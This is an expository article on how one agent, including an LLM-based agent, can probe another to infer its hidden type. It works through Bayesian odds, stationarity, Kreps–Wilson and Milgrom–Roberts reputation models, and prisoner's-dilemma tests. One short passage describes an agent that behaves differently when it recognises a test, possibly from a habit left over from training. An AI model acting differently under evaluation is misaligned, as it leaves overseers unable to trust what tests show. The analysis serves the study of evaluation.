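# Probing other AI agents to infer their type: what Kreps–Wilson reputation models justify, and when an adaptive counterpart defeats the inference

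## Hidden types, probes and the assumption that behaviour stays fixed

In game theory and artificial intelligence, probing another agent means provoking a response from it and inferring from that response what kind of agent it is. The agent may be a firm, a person, a simple program or a system built on a language model. Economists have studied this inference closely since 1982, when David Kreps and Robert Wilson published a model of a chain store whose potential rivals learn from its conduct whether it will fight them. The inference always requires some assumption about how the agent's past behaviour relates to its future behaviour, but the agent may adapt, sometimes because someone is watching.

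*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) works out a case in which a team that keeps an archive can draw on a junior source of counterexamples, whose reliability it does not know. The team can rely on the source straight away or first run a trial at a cost of 0.30. The trial is informative, but the better decisions it allows save only 0.046 on average, so running it raises the team's expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. In some of the paper's other simulated collaborations, ordinary work also provides information, because the deciding agent sees how its partner performs when it delegates a job but not when it takes the job over. In 17 scenarios, no result of the available trials would change what the deciding agent should do next, so those trials would be worthless even at zero cost.

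The *prober* is the agent that acts partly to learn, and the *counterpart* is the agent it is trying to identify. The counterpart's *type* is a lasting hidden feature that shapes its behaviour, such as its payoffs, its decision rule or the model that runs it. Economists who follow John Harsanyi usually use the word to mean private information about payoffs. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2017), defines a type as a complete specification of behaviour, which takes the history of play and returns a probability for each available action.

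A *probe* is an action that the prober chooses at least partly because it expects different types to respond differently. An observer who only watches sees just the situations that happen to arise. *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference in a grid world where one agent walks to the far side of a wall through the nearest gap. If the gap never moves, a watcher sees a single path and cannot tell a habit of taking that path from a search for the shortest route. A prober that removes a block from the wall opens a new gap and sees the walker change course. The prober earned a reward whenever its internal estimate of the walker changed, and the models it learned predicted behaviour in new layouts better than models learned by watching or by random interference. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous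 Agents* (2023), the prober similarly picks the actions that maximise a statistical distance between its current belief and the belief it expects to hold afterwards.

The walker in the grid world was a planning program that followed a fixed rule, and Shu and colleagues assumed that its behaviour would always reflect its true skills and intentions.

### Two types and eleven rounds

Before seeing anything, the prober gives each type a *prior* probability. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability of the type after an observation. With two candidate types the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

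posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable the observed action is under one type than under the other. If the counterpart plays action a after a history of play h, the ratio in favour of type 2 is P(a | type 2, h) ÷ P(a | type 1, h). A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) gave language models a version of this problem small enough to work by hand. In each round the counterpart plays A or B. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 plays A with probability 0.63, independently each time. Seeing A therefore multiplies the odds on type 2 by 0.63 ÷ 0.28 = 2.25, and seeing B multiplies them by 0.37 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.51. Starting from even odds, the sequence A, A, B changes the odds on type 2 to 2.25, then 5.06, then 2.60.

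Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. An A adds 0.81 to the natural log of the odds and a B subtracts 0.67. If the counterpart is type 2, the average gain per round is 0.63 × 0.81 − 0.37 × 0.67, or about 0.26. Odds of 19 to 1, a posterior of 95%, are 2.94 above even odds on this scale, so the prober reaches them after roughly 11 rounds.

That is an average, and single runs vary a good deal. Over 11 rounds, a type 2 counterpart most often plays seven As and four Bs, which gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of type 2. But in about 7% of runs it plays A four times or fewer, and the odds then favour type 1.

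A prober that can choose the situation may do much better. In another version of the task, rounds are either blue or red. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.5 in blue rounds and 0.82 in red ones, while type 2 plays it with probability 0.8 in blue rounds and 0.05 in red ones. The models in the experiment could not pick the colour, but a prober that could would learn more from red rounds, because the types differ more there. Against a type 2 counterpart, a blue round adds about 0.19 on average to the log odds in favour of type 2, and a red round adds about 1.44. Reaching the same 19 to 1 odds therefore takes around fifteen blue rounds or two red ones.

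### Where stationarity enters

The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is conditioned on the whole history h, but the worked example dropped h and used 0.28 and 0.63 in every round. Replacing P(a | type, h) with P(a | type) assumes *stationarity*, which means that each type responds to the same situation with the same probabilities throughout. (The coloured rounds are still stationary, since the probabilities change with the situation and not with time.) Because h includes the prober's own moves, the assumption also implies that probing does not change the counterpart's behaviour.

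If a type 1 counterpart copies the frequencies of type 2, a prober that keeps using the old likelihoods still adds 0.26 per round to the log odds on type 2. After 11 rounds it is about 95% sure, wrongly, that the counterpart is type 2. The correct likelihood ratio in those rounds is 0.63 ÷ 0.63 = 1, so the correct posterior equals the prior. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly but use different likelihoods.

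The baseline also assumes that the true type is on the prober's list. A counterpart that plays A nine times out of ten matches neither candidate, but the log odds on type 2 would still rise by about 0.66 a round. The prober would reach 19 to 1 in fewer than five rounds, faster than against a genuine type 2. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies the conditions under which beliefs about such hypothesised types are correct. Albrecht and Stone point out that a posterior ranks the models under consideration without establishing that any of them is correct. They recommend separately comparing a model's predicted frequencies with the counterpart's actual behaviour and rejecting the model if the two diverge. In this example, a run with 90% As would soon look wrong for a type that should produce 63%.

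### What the prober may want to know

How much these assumptions matter depends on what the prober wants to infer. They matter least for predicting the counterpart's next action in a familiar situation. At odds of 19 to 1 in favour of type 2, the predicted probability of A is 0.95 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.28, or about 0.61. A prober that didn't consider types at all could have made nearly the same forecast from how often the counterpart had chosen A before.

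Predicting how a counterpart will respond in an untried situation takes more than counting its past responses. Suppose a prober has seen only blue rounds, and the counterpart played A in about half of them. Counting gives a good forecast for the next blue round but none for a red one. Inferring that the counterpart is type 1, and will therefore play A in 82% of red rounds, depends entirely on the list of types, which links behaviour in one colour to behaviour in the other. Chu and Huang describe a practical case of the same problem, in which a partner's success under guidance is limited evidence about how it will perform alone.

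The prober may also want to know the type itself, for instance to learn the counterpart's payoffs or which model runs it. If two types respond the same way in every situation the prober has tried, the odds between them stay at their prior value however often it repeats those situations.

Success against a counterpart is a poor guide to whether an agent has inferred its type. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs and action probabilities the experimenters could read exactly. Training on past play raised a small model's payoffs against an opponent that models how others learn. But on six recorded matches, the trained model's forecasts of the opponent's next action were less accurate than a constant guess of one half.

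### Four meanings of "adaptive"

The assumption that behaviour stays fixed (stationarity) easily fails when the other agent can learn, as Albrecht and Stone note in their list of open problems. But researchers use "adaptive" in several senses, and each sense raises different questions for a prober.

A *reactive* counterpart responds to past play through a rule that does not change. The usual example is tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Its actions vary, but *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classes it as stationary because its rule depends on past actions and not on which round it is. The prober can keep the baseline if it counts recent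 play as part of the situation. It must then work out how many past rounds the rule depends on, and which sequence of its own moves would distinguish one rule from another. If the prober always cooperates, it cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

A *learning* counterpart changes its rule as it gains experience, so it may respond to the same situation one way in round 5 and another way in round 50. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this as a moving target. Probes are part of the experience the counterpart learns from, so probing may alter the behaviour the prober is trying to measure. This leaves open whether the prober's forecasts ever catch up with the changing behaviour and, if they do, whether there is still a lasting type behind it.

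A *strategic* counterpart chooses its behaviour knowing that others will draw conclusions from it. This gives the type 1 agent that copies type 2 a reason for doing so. Game theorists say that types *pool* when they behave alike, so that an observer cannot tell them apart by their behaviour, and *separate* when they behave differently. With a strategic counterpart, the prober needs to know which types gain from imitation, what they lose by it and how long they will keep it up.

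Finally, a counterpart may behave differently when it recognises a test. A restaurant that knows the inspector by sight does this, and an agent might do it out of a habit left over from training, without considering its reputation. In terms of the coloured rounds, tests are one colour and ordinary business is another. Even if the prober correctly infers how the counterpart behaves in tests, the inference may not carry over to ordinary business, and the prober may not be able to design a probe that the counterpart won't recognise as a test.

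### Repeated games, discounting and equilibrium

Whether imitation benefits the counterpart depends on what it gains later from the impression it makes now. Economists study this in *repeated games*, in which the players face the same *stage game* every round and can respond to earlier rounds. Later payoffs usually count for less, so a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by δ^t, where δ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, an extra 1 in every future round is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 now, so a counterpart would accept a loss of up to 9 today to secure it. At δ = 0.5, it would accept a loss of at most 1. If both players know which round is the last, they can work out what will happen in that round and reason back to the start, a method called *backward induction*.

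A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. A prober can use an equilibrium to derive likelihoods that nobody has specified. In a third version of the task from Sobotka and colleagues, the two types differ only in their payoffs. Solving the two games gives an equilibrium in which type 1 plays A about 51% of the time and one in which type 2 plays it 70% of the time, so seeing A multiplies the odds on type 2 by roughly 1.4.

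Those figures come from treating each payoff table as known to both players. If the prober is unsure of the payoffs and the counterpart is aware of this, the calculation becomes circular, because the prober's beliefs depend on how each type behaves, which in turn depends on what the prober will come to believe. *Sequential equilibrium*, which Kreps and Wilson also introduced in 1982, solves for beliefs and strategies together. Every move must be optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Bayes' rule does not apply after an action that no type was supposed to take, since both likelihoods are then zero.

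## The Kreps–Wilson model and what a probe reveals in it

Kreps and Wilson used sequential equilibrium to resolve a puzzle that Reinhard Selten had published four years earlier. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a potential competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain store either fights, for instance with a price war, or gives in and shares the market. Everyone sees all the earlier moves.

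Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, call the chain store the monopolist. Most later authors call it the *incumbent* and its potential competitors the *entrants*. Each town is one stage of the game, with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Entrant | Weak incumbent | Strong incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Entrant enters, incumbent gives in | b | 0 | −1 |
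| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

The parameter b lies between 0 and 1, so an entrant gains if the incumbent gives in and loses if the incumbent fights. The value of being left alone, a, is greater than 1, so a weak incumbent would fight once to deter one later entrant. Selten's chain store corresponds to the weak incumbent. Kreps and Wilson added the strong one, which prefers fighting an entrant to giving in.

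### The chain-store paradox

Suppose everyone knows that the incumbent is weak. In the last town, giving in yields 0 and fighting yields −1, so the incumbent gives in, as there are no later entrants to deter. The last entrant foresees this and enters. In the second-last town, fighting would lower the incumbent's payoff by 1 and change nothing in the last town, so it gives in there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters and the incumbent never fights.

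Selten accepted the logic but did not expect well-informed people to play this way. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) gives the chain store's payoffs in the original version: 5 in a town where the competitor stays out, 2 where the store shares the market and 0 where it fights. Sharing the market in all 20 towns earns the store 40. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) considers a store that fights the first seven competitors and so deters the next nine, earning 45 from those nine towns alone. A competitor that has watched seven price wars might sensibly stay out, but by backward induction it should enter however many fights it has seen.

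In this argument, competitors already know the incumbent's payoffs, so they treat each fight as a mistake and learn nothing from it about what the incumbent will do next.

### Adding a small doubt

Rosenthal proposed that each player assign subjective probabilities to the others' moves and then treat the game as a one-person decision problem. If entrants think the incumbent is more likely to fight when it has more to gain from fighting, that belief can deter most of them. Kreps and Wilson credited Rosenthal with the insight that Selten's assumption of complete information causes the paradox, but they wanted to derive the entrants' expectations instead of assuming them.

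They therefore supposed that the entrants are unsure of the incumbent's payoffs. The incumbent may have lower costs than its rivals realise, or its owner may enjoy being tough. The incumbent knows whether it is weak or strong, and the entrants begin with a small prior probability that it is strong. Kreps and Wilson write δ for this prior and ρ for the discount factor. They count stages backwards, so entrant N moves first and entrant 1 last, and n is the number of stages left, including the current one. The incumbent's reputation at the start of stage n is p_n, the probability that it is strong given everything that has happened so far.

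Without discounting, the equilibrium has four parts:

- Entrant n enters if p_n is below b^n and stays out if p_n is above b^n. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/a.
- A strong incumbent always fights.
- A weak incumbent gives in at stage 1. At earlier stages it fights for certain if p_n is at least b^(n−1). Otherwise it fights with probability f = (1 − b^(n−1)) p_n ÷ ((1 − p_n) b^(n−1)).
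- If nobody enters, the reputation stays the same. If the incumbent gives in, its reputation falls to 0 and stays there. If it fights, its reputation becomes b^(n−1) or remains at p_n, whichever is higher.

Because b is less than 1, the entrants' threshold b^n shrinks as n grows, so a reputation far too small to deter the last entrant can deter one that moves when many stages remain.

### Deriving the posterior after a fight

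The update after a fight follows from Bayes' rule. When the weak incumbent is randomising, the overall probability of a fight is

p_n + (1 − p_n) f = p_n + p_n (1 − b^(n−1)) ÷ b^(n−1) = p_n ÷ b^(n−1).

A strong incumbent always fights, so the posterior after a fight is p_n divided by the total probability of a fight. This posterior equals b^(n−1), so the probability of a fight is p_n ÷ b^(n−1). An entrant's expected payoff from entering is b minus that probability, so entry is worthwhile when p_n ÷ b^(n−1) is less than b, which means that p_n is less than b^n.

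No other value of f would work. If weak incumbents never fought at this stage, a fight would prove that the incumbent was strong and deter every later entrant, so a weak incumbent would want to fight. If weak incumbents always fought, a fight would leave the reputation at p_n, which is too low to deter the next entrant, so a weak incumbent would do better to give in. A weak incumbent must therefore fight some of the time, and it will randomise only if fighting and giving in are equally good.

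Giving in earns the incumbent 0 from that point on, because everyone then knows it is weak and Selten's argument applies. Fighting loses 1 now, so the incumbent is indifferent between the two only if fighting earns back exactly 1 on average. It does if it raises the incumbent's reputation to b^(n−1), where the next entrant is indifferent and stays out with probability 1/a, which gives the incumbent a 1/a chance of earning a.

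### A prior of one in ten

Kreps and Wilson illustrate the equilibrium with δ = 1/10 and b = 1/2. Entry can be treated as a probe, since the entrant acts and then sees a response that may depend on the incumbent's type. The table shows what a probe does at each stage if the incumbent's reputation is still 1/10 when the stage begins. The last column gives the expected reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about the type. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a prior of 1/10 has about 0.47 bits.

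| Stages left | Chance that a weak incumbent fights | Overall chance of a fight | Posterior after a fight | Entrant's expected payoff | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 | 1 | 1/10 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7/9 | 0.8 | 1/8 | −0.3 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1/4 | +0.1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 0.2 | 1/2 | +0.3 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.4 | 0.47 |

With five or more stages left, both types fight for certain. They pool, so a probe costs the entrant 1/2 and teaches it nothing. At stage 4 a weak incumbent sometimes gives in, but a fight still barely changes the odds, and entry loses money on average. Stage 3 is the first at which entry pays, and entrant 3 enters. (Stages 2 and 1 would only begin with a reputation of 1/10 if entrant 3 had mistakenly stayed out.)

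In a game of 1,000 stages, therefore, nobody would enter or learn anything in the first 997 stages, because the incumbent's willingness to fight keeps its rivals away.

At stage 3 the incumbent gives in with probability 0.6, and the last two entrants then enter without resistance. If it fights, its reputation rises to 1/4 and entrant 2 is indifferent. If entrant 2 enters, a weak incumbent fights again with probability 1/3. Fighting raises its reputation to 1/2 and makes entrant 1 indifferent too. With a = 2, a weak incumbent has a 1 in 36 chance of reaching the end without giving in.

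Even with a much smaller prior of one in a thousand, and b still at 1/2, entrants stay out whenever more than ten stages remain. For any positive prior, the weak incumbent's average payoff per stage approaches a as the game gets longer, whereas with a prior of zero it is 0.

### A prober that assumes weak incumbents never fight

Suppose a prober derives its likelihoods from the one-shot game, in which a weak incumbent gives in, and so assumes that a strong incumbent always fights and a weak one never does. Starting from the correct prior of 1/10 that the incumbent is strong, it expects a fight one time in ten and a payoff of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from entering. But with five or more stages left, the incumbent always fights, and the prober loses 0.5 each time it enters.

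The prober then makes a second mistake. It assumes that only a strong incumbent could have fought, so its posterior that the incumbent is strong jumps to 1. But nine out of ten incumbents that fight at these stages are weak, and even at stage 3, three out of four are. If the prober has further chances to enter, its false certainty keeps it out of the market to the end, including at stage 1, where entry would have been worth 0.4 on average.

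Only at stage 1 are its likelihoods correct, because a weak incumbent then has no future to protect.

### When one probe separates the types

A weak incumbent also has little reason to protect the future if it discounts later payoffs heavily. A fight costs it 1 immediately. The most it could gain in return is that every later entrant stays out, which even in an endless game is worth

aρ + aρ² + aρ³ + … = aρ ÷ (1 − ρ).

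This is less than 1 exactly when ρ is below 1 ÷ (a + 1). With a = 2 the critical discount factor is 1/3, and with a = 9 it is 1/10. Below that value, the weak incumbent cannot gain by imitation, however many entrants remain. Kreps and Wilson find that it then gives in at the first entry, so a single probe separates the types, and the prober that assumes weak incumbents never fight would be right. Entrants enter if the incumbent's reputation is below b and stay out if it is above. In the example, the first entrant would expect a payoff of 0.4 and obtain all 0.47 bits.

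If ρ is between 1 ÷ (a + 1) and 1 ÷ a, the incumbent gains less from deterring one later entrant than it loses in a fight, but deterring several can make up for the loss. Entrants still stay out early in a long game, although play near the end becomes more complicated. If ρ is above 1 ÷ a, the equilibrium is the same as without discounting, except that entrants randomise with different probabilities.

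The same comparison applies when fighting costs some other amount. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) uses x for the cost of a fight and v for the value of being left alone for one period. Fighting is never worthwhile if x is at least vρ/(1 − ρ). A prober could therefore get a revealing response even from a fairly patient counterpart if imitation cost enough. The future gain also depends on the reputation staying attached to its owner. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) does not take this for granted in markets where software agents can cheaply replace their identities.

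Outside evidence about the incumbent also weakens its incentive to fight. Dilmé and Kolb let a public signal about the incumbent's type arrive after every stage, whether or not anyone enters. A weak incumbent can still raise its reputation by fighting, but the signals tend to lower it again. In the original model, the incumbent deters all the early entrants if the game is long enough. With the signals, it does so only if the cost of fighting is below a threshold. This threshold stays finite as the discount factor approaches 1, so even an extremely patient incumbent cannot achieve full deterrence if the cost is above it.

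### Reading a response that neither type should give

With many stages left, both types of incumbent fight in equilibrium, so the entrants can't use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs if the incumbent gives in. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) require players to hold some belief even then, and in the chain-store game they assume that entrants take any incumbent that gives in to be weak.

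Entrants have some freedom in how far they lower the incumbent's reputation when it gives in early, but in the worked example it must fall from 1/10 to below 1/16. If it stayed higher, giving in would deter as many later entrants as fighting, and a weak incumbent would give in to avoid the cost of fighting.

In some equilibria, an entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson describe a game with two stages, b = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3 that the incumbent is strong. Entrant 2 enters first, and both types of incumbent give in. Entrant 1 stays out if the incumbent gave in but enters if it fought, because a fight would lower entrant 1's estimate that the incumbent is strong from 2/3 to 1/4. A strong incumbent would rather fight at stage 2, but that would bring in entrant 1, so it gives in and collects a at the last stage. Since neither type fights at stage 2, no observation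 contradicts entrant 1's belief, and these strategies and beliefs form a sequential equilibrium.

Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring *plausible beliefs*. If two histories differ only in that the incumbent fought at some points in one where it gave in during the other, the history with more fighting must not make the incumbent look weaker. Under this condition, all sequential equilibria lead to the same behaviour along the path of play, unless δ equals one of the thresholds b^n.

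The condition is reasonable for a price war, where it is hard to see why fighting would suggest weakness. For a less familiar kind of counterpart, a prober may have no such intuition about what a surprising response indicates, and requiring beliefs to be consistent with Bayes' rule will not supply one.

### One prober that can try again

Each entrant in the model gets only one chance to enter, so it cannot use what it learns. A prober that meets the incumbent in every town could accept an early loss to make better decisions later. Kreps and Wilson nevertheless report that replacing the N entrants with one repeated entrant leaves this equilibrium unchanged, and they leave the proof to the reader.

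Stage 4 illustrates why. By entering, the repeated entrant loses 0.3 on average in that stage. With probability 0.2 the incumbent gives in, and the entrant then earns 1/2 in each of the last three towns, or 1.5 in total. With probability 0.8 the incumbent fights, and the last three towns are then worth 0.625 to the entrant. Their average value is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.8, the same as if the entrant had stayed out of stage 4. The information from the probe therefore has no value, and entering leaves the entrant 0.3 worse off on average.

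When the incumbent randomises, a probe cannot improve the entrant's decision about the next town, because entering is a best choice whether the incumbent fights or gives in. A fight raises the incumbent's reputation only to the point where the entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out, and if the incumbent gives in, the entrant prefers to enter.

Kreps and Wilson attribute the result at least partly to the incumbent's knowledge of the entrant's payoffs. If the incumbent is also uncertain about the entrant, the entrant also has reason to build a reputation, and the equilibrium changes.

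### When everyone knows the type

Kreps and Wilson report Paul Milgrom's observation that reputation can still matter even when everybody knows the incumbent is weak. It stops mattering only if the weakness is *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, construct an example with two entrants and three equally likely situations. In the first, the incumbent automatically fights. In the second and third, it prefers to give in, and these two differ only in what the second entrant knows. The second entrant cannot tell the first situation from the second, but in the third it knows that the incumbent prefers to give in. The first entrant knows which situation it is in. The incumbent knows its own payoffs but cannot tell the second situation from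 the third.

Suppose the third situation holds, so both entrants know that the incumbent would rather give in. A fight with the first entrant costs the incumbent 0.2. The incumbent thinks there is an even chance that the second entrant is still unsure and that the fight will keep it out, which would be worth 1. Fighting brings 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, while giving in brings 0. The incumbent would fight, and the first entrant can work this out, so it stays out of the market.

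The first entrant knows the incumbent's type, but it still cannot expect the incumbent to act as it would in a single encounter, because the incumbent is trying to influence the second entrant. To predict the response to its entry, the first entrant also needs to know what the incumbent believes the second entrant knows.

### Milgrom and Roberts's version

Milgrom and Roberts published their paper in the same journal issue as Kreps and Wilson's. They wanted to show that a firm could rationally cut its prices to hurt a new rival even if it never recovered the loss in that market. Their examples include shipping lines that used "fighting ships" against newcomers early in the twentieth century.

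According to Trockel, Kreps and Wilson's entrants are unsure of the incumbent's payoffs, while Milgrom and Roberts's entrants think the incumbent may have no choice about how to respond. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, fighting in a single market always costs an ordinary incumbent more than sharing it. But entrants put a small probability on the incumbent being a commitment type that mechanically fights every time, and another small probability on it mechanically sharing every time.

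Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that one can usually redescribe a commitment type as a type with unusual payoffs, provided those payoffs make its fixed action the best choice throughout the repeated game, not just in a single stage. Kreps and Wilson's strong incumbent does not meet this condition, since it prefers to fight in any one town but gave in at stage 2 of the two-stage example to keep the next entrant away. A mechanical fighter never gives in, so giving in always rules that type out, and Milgrom and Roberts therefore obtain a unique sequential equilibrium without having to assume plausible beliefs.

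They also replace the single weak type with a continuous range of types, each with its own cost of fighting. No incumbent has to randomise. At each stage, ordinary incumbents whose cost is below a cutoff fight, and the rest share. The cutoff is highest when many markets remain and falls towards the end. Entrants who see a fight learn that the incumbent's cost was below the cutoff at that stage. They learn nothing more about an ordinary incumbent's cost from a second fight if the cutoff has not fallen, because any ordinary incumbent that fought the first time would fight again.

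Entrants also differ in how good their alternatives are, which each knows privately. Some have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they expect a fight, so fights can occur early in the game. Kreps and Wilson's entrants never provoke one that early. Entrants have an additional reason to test the incumbent early because it might be committed to sharing, and a fight rules that out. But when many markets remain and the costs of fighting are moderate, they still cannot distinguish a mechanical fighter from an ordinary firm protecting its reputation.

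Milgrom and Roberts also calculate how many times entrants would test an incumbent that always fought. Suppose every entrant has an alternative worth at least three quarters of what it would earn by entering unopposed. If entrants think the chance of a mechanical fighter is about one in a thousand, at most 4 will enter. At one in a million the maximum is 9, and at one in a billion it is 14. These limits do not depend on the number of markets.

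### What the model justifies

All of these results depend on which unusual type the entrants think the incumbent might be. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, notes that a small chance of an incumbent that always accommodates would not change Selten's outcome. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any result by choosing the initial uncertainty cleverly, and conceded that game theory does not help in choosing it. Trockel accepts that real entrants are usually uncertain, but points out that adding uncertainty does not explain why deterrence seems reasonable in Selten's original game, which has none.

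If the prior is right, the model justifies inferring an incumbent's type from its behaviour, because the entrants' beliefs are correct on average. In the worked example, one in four of the incumbents that fight at stage 3 is strong, which is the probability the entrants assign. This holds even though weak incumbents know the entrants are watching and choose their responses accordingly.

In the model, the evidential weight of a fight depends on the stage at which it occurs. With a reputation of 1/10, a fight multiplies the odds that the incumbent is strong by 1 if five or more stages remain, by 9/7 at stage 4, by 3 at stage 3 and by 9 at stage 2. At stage 1, a fight proves that the incumbent is strong. Suppose a prober has learned from many earlier games that weak incumbents fight a third of the time at stage 3, and then uses that figure at stages 10, 9, 8 and 7 of a new game. After four fights,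 it multiplies its prior odds of 1 to 9 by 81 and becomes 90% confident that the incumbent is strong, although the correct probability is still 10%.

The likelihoods also depend on the entrants' prior. If the incumbent's reputation at the start of stage 3 is one in a thousand instead of one in ten, a weak incumbent fights only about 0.3% of the time instead of a third. A fight then multiplies the odds by 333, and the posterior is again 1/4. A prober therefore cannot measure how weak incumbents behave towards one group of entrants and combine the result with a different group's prior. It has to work out what a weak incumbent would do given the number of stages left, the entrants' payoffs and the reputation the incumbent believes it has.

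## What probing costs the prober, and why a counterpart hides

An entrant in the chain-store model makes one move and leaves, so it loses only 1 − b if the incumbent fights. A prober that must keep dealing with its counterpart can lose much more, because the counterpart may treat it differently afterwards.

### Retaliation against a test

A prober and its counterpart are playing a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Ten rounds remain, and both players have always cooperated so far. The counterpart may be an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player or a *grim trigger* player, which cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects forever. All three behave alike until the prober defects. The table shows the prober's total over the ten rounds.

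| Prober's plan | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 32 | 29 | 5 |
| Defect throughout | 50 | 14 | 14 |

Against tit-for-tat, a single test defection earns the prober 5 points instead of 3, but retaliation in the next round leaves it with 0 instead of 3. Cooperation then resumes, so the prober loses 1 point in all. Suppose the prober has already ruled out grim trigger. It can defect once, cooperate in the next round while it watches the response, and defect in the last eight rounds if the counterpart didn't retaliate. This earns 48 points against an unconditional cooperator, 18 more than cooperating throughout. The test therefore raises the prober's expected score if more than one counterpart in 19 is an unconditional cooperator.

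Against grim trigger, the same test ends cooperation for good. Suppose that T rounds remain and that the counterpart is either grim, with probability q, or an unconditional cooperator. Defecting throughout earns 5 + (T − 1), or T + 4, against the grim type and 5T against the other. Cooperating throughout earns 3T against either. Defecting is better if

q(T + 4) + (1 − q)5T > 3T, which simplifies to q < T ÷ (2(T − 1)).

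With ten rounds left the threshold is 0.56, and it falls towards 1/2 as T grows. The comparison slightly favours defection because it ignores that a prober that otherwise cooperates can defect safely in the last round. Including that defection adds 2 to the cooperative plan's payoff and makes the threshold exactly 1/2 for any T above 1.

After its first defection, the prober should keep defecting against either of these two types, so learning the type through the test doesn't help it. Knowing the type beforehand would. At q = 1/2 with ten rounds left, an informed prober would earn 50 from the unconditional cooperator and 32 from the grim type, or 41 on average, while an uninformed one can expect only 32. But the only probe that separates the types also ends the grim type's cooperation, which the prober wanted to preserve.

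### When the counterpart is also judging the prober

Kreps and Wilson also analyse a version of the chain-store game with a single entrant that can enter at every stage and whose payoffs the incumbent does not know. A weak entrant has b between 0 and 1, as before. A strong entrant has b above 1, so it gains from entering even if the incumbent fights.

In the equilibrium they describe, a strong entrant always enters and a strong incumbent always fights. Each weak player decides how long to imitate the strong type, in what economists call a *war of attrition*. Until one of them yields, a weak incumbent loses 1 per stage and a weak entrant loses 1 − b. If the entrant stays out, it reveals that it is weak, and the incumbent can then deter it as in the original model. If the incumbent gives in, the entrant enters unopposed for the rest of the game.

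Every further entry is therefore a signal as well as a probe. A weak entrant might have stopped by now and a strong one would not, so the incumbent now thinks the entrant is more likely to be strong. Likewise, every further fight makes the entrant think the incumbent is more likely to be strong.

Kreps and Wilson solve the game in continuous time. With time t left, a weak incumbent would gain at if the entrant gave up, and holding out costs it 1 per unit of time. It is willing to randomise only if, by its own estimate, the entrant gives up at the rate 1/(at). By the same reasoning, the incumbent must give in at the rate (1 − b)/(bt). Let p be the probability that the incumbent is strong and q the probability that the entrant is. As the fight continues, both rise together along the curve

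q = p^c, where c = b ÷ ((1 − b)a).

With a = 2 and b = 1/2, the curve is the square root of p. If both priors are 1/10, the entrant starts below the curve, which is at q = 0.32 when p = 0.10. A weak entrant therefore stays out at the start with probability 0.76, and an entry raises q from 0.10 to 0.32. If both sides are still fighting when half the time has gone, p is 0.20 and q is 0.45. If they are still fighting with a tenth of the time left, p and q both reach 1, because any weak player would have yielded by then.

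A weak entrant's expected payoff in this example is zero. It learns about the incumbent by entering, but its expected losses from fighting cancel its expected gains from the incumbent yielding. A weak incumbent also does worse, expecting about 1.37T over a game of length T, compared with 2T when everyone knows that the entrant is weak.

A long war of attrition requires both sides to have a reputation worth protecting, so the result changes if a new entrant arrives at each stage, even if all the entrants have the same payoffs. The first entrant has no later stages in which to profit from looking strong, so if it is weak it nearly always stays out. Kreps and Wilson find that a weak incumbent is still quite likely to fight the first few entries to deter weak entrants.

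### Cooperation that depends on not finding out

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the counterpart can also sustain cooperation. With a known last round, backward induction predicts defection in every round. In the paper's model, one player, here the prober, assigns a small probability q to the counterpart being able to play only tit-for-tat. An ordinary counterpart then has reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because departing from it even once reveals its type, and both players defect from then on.

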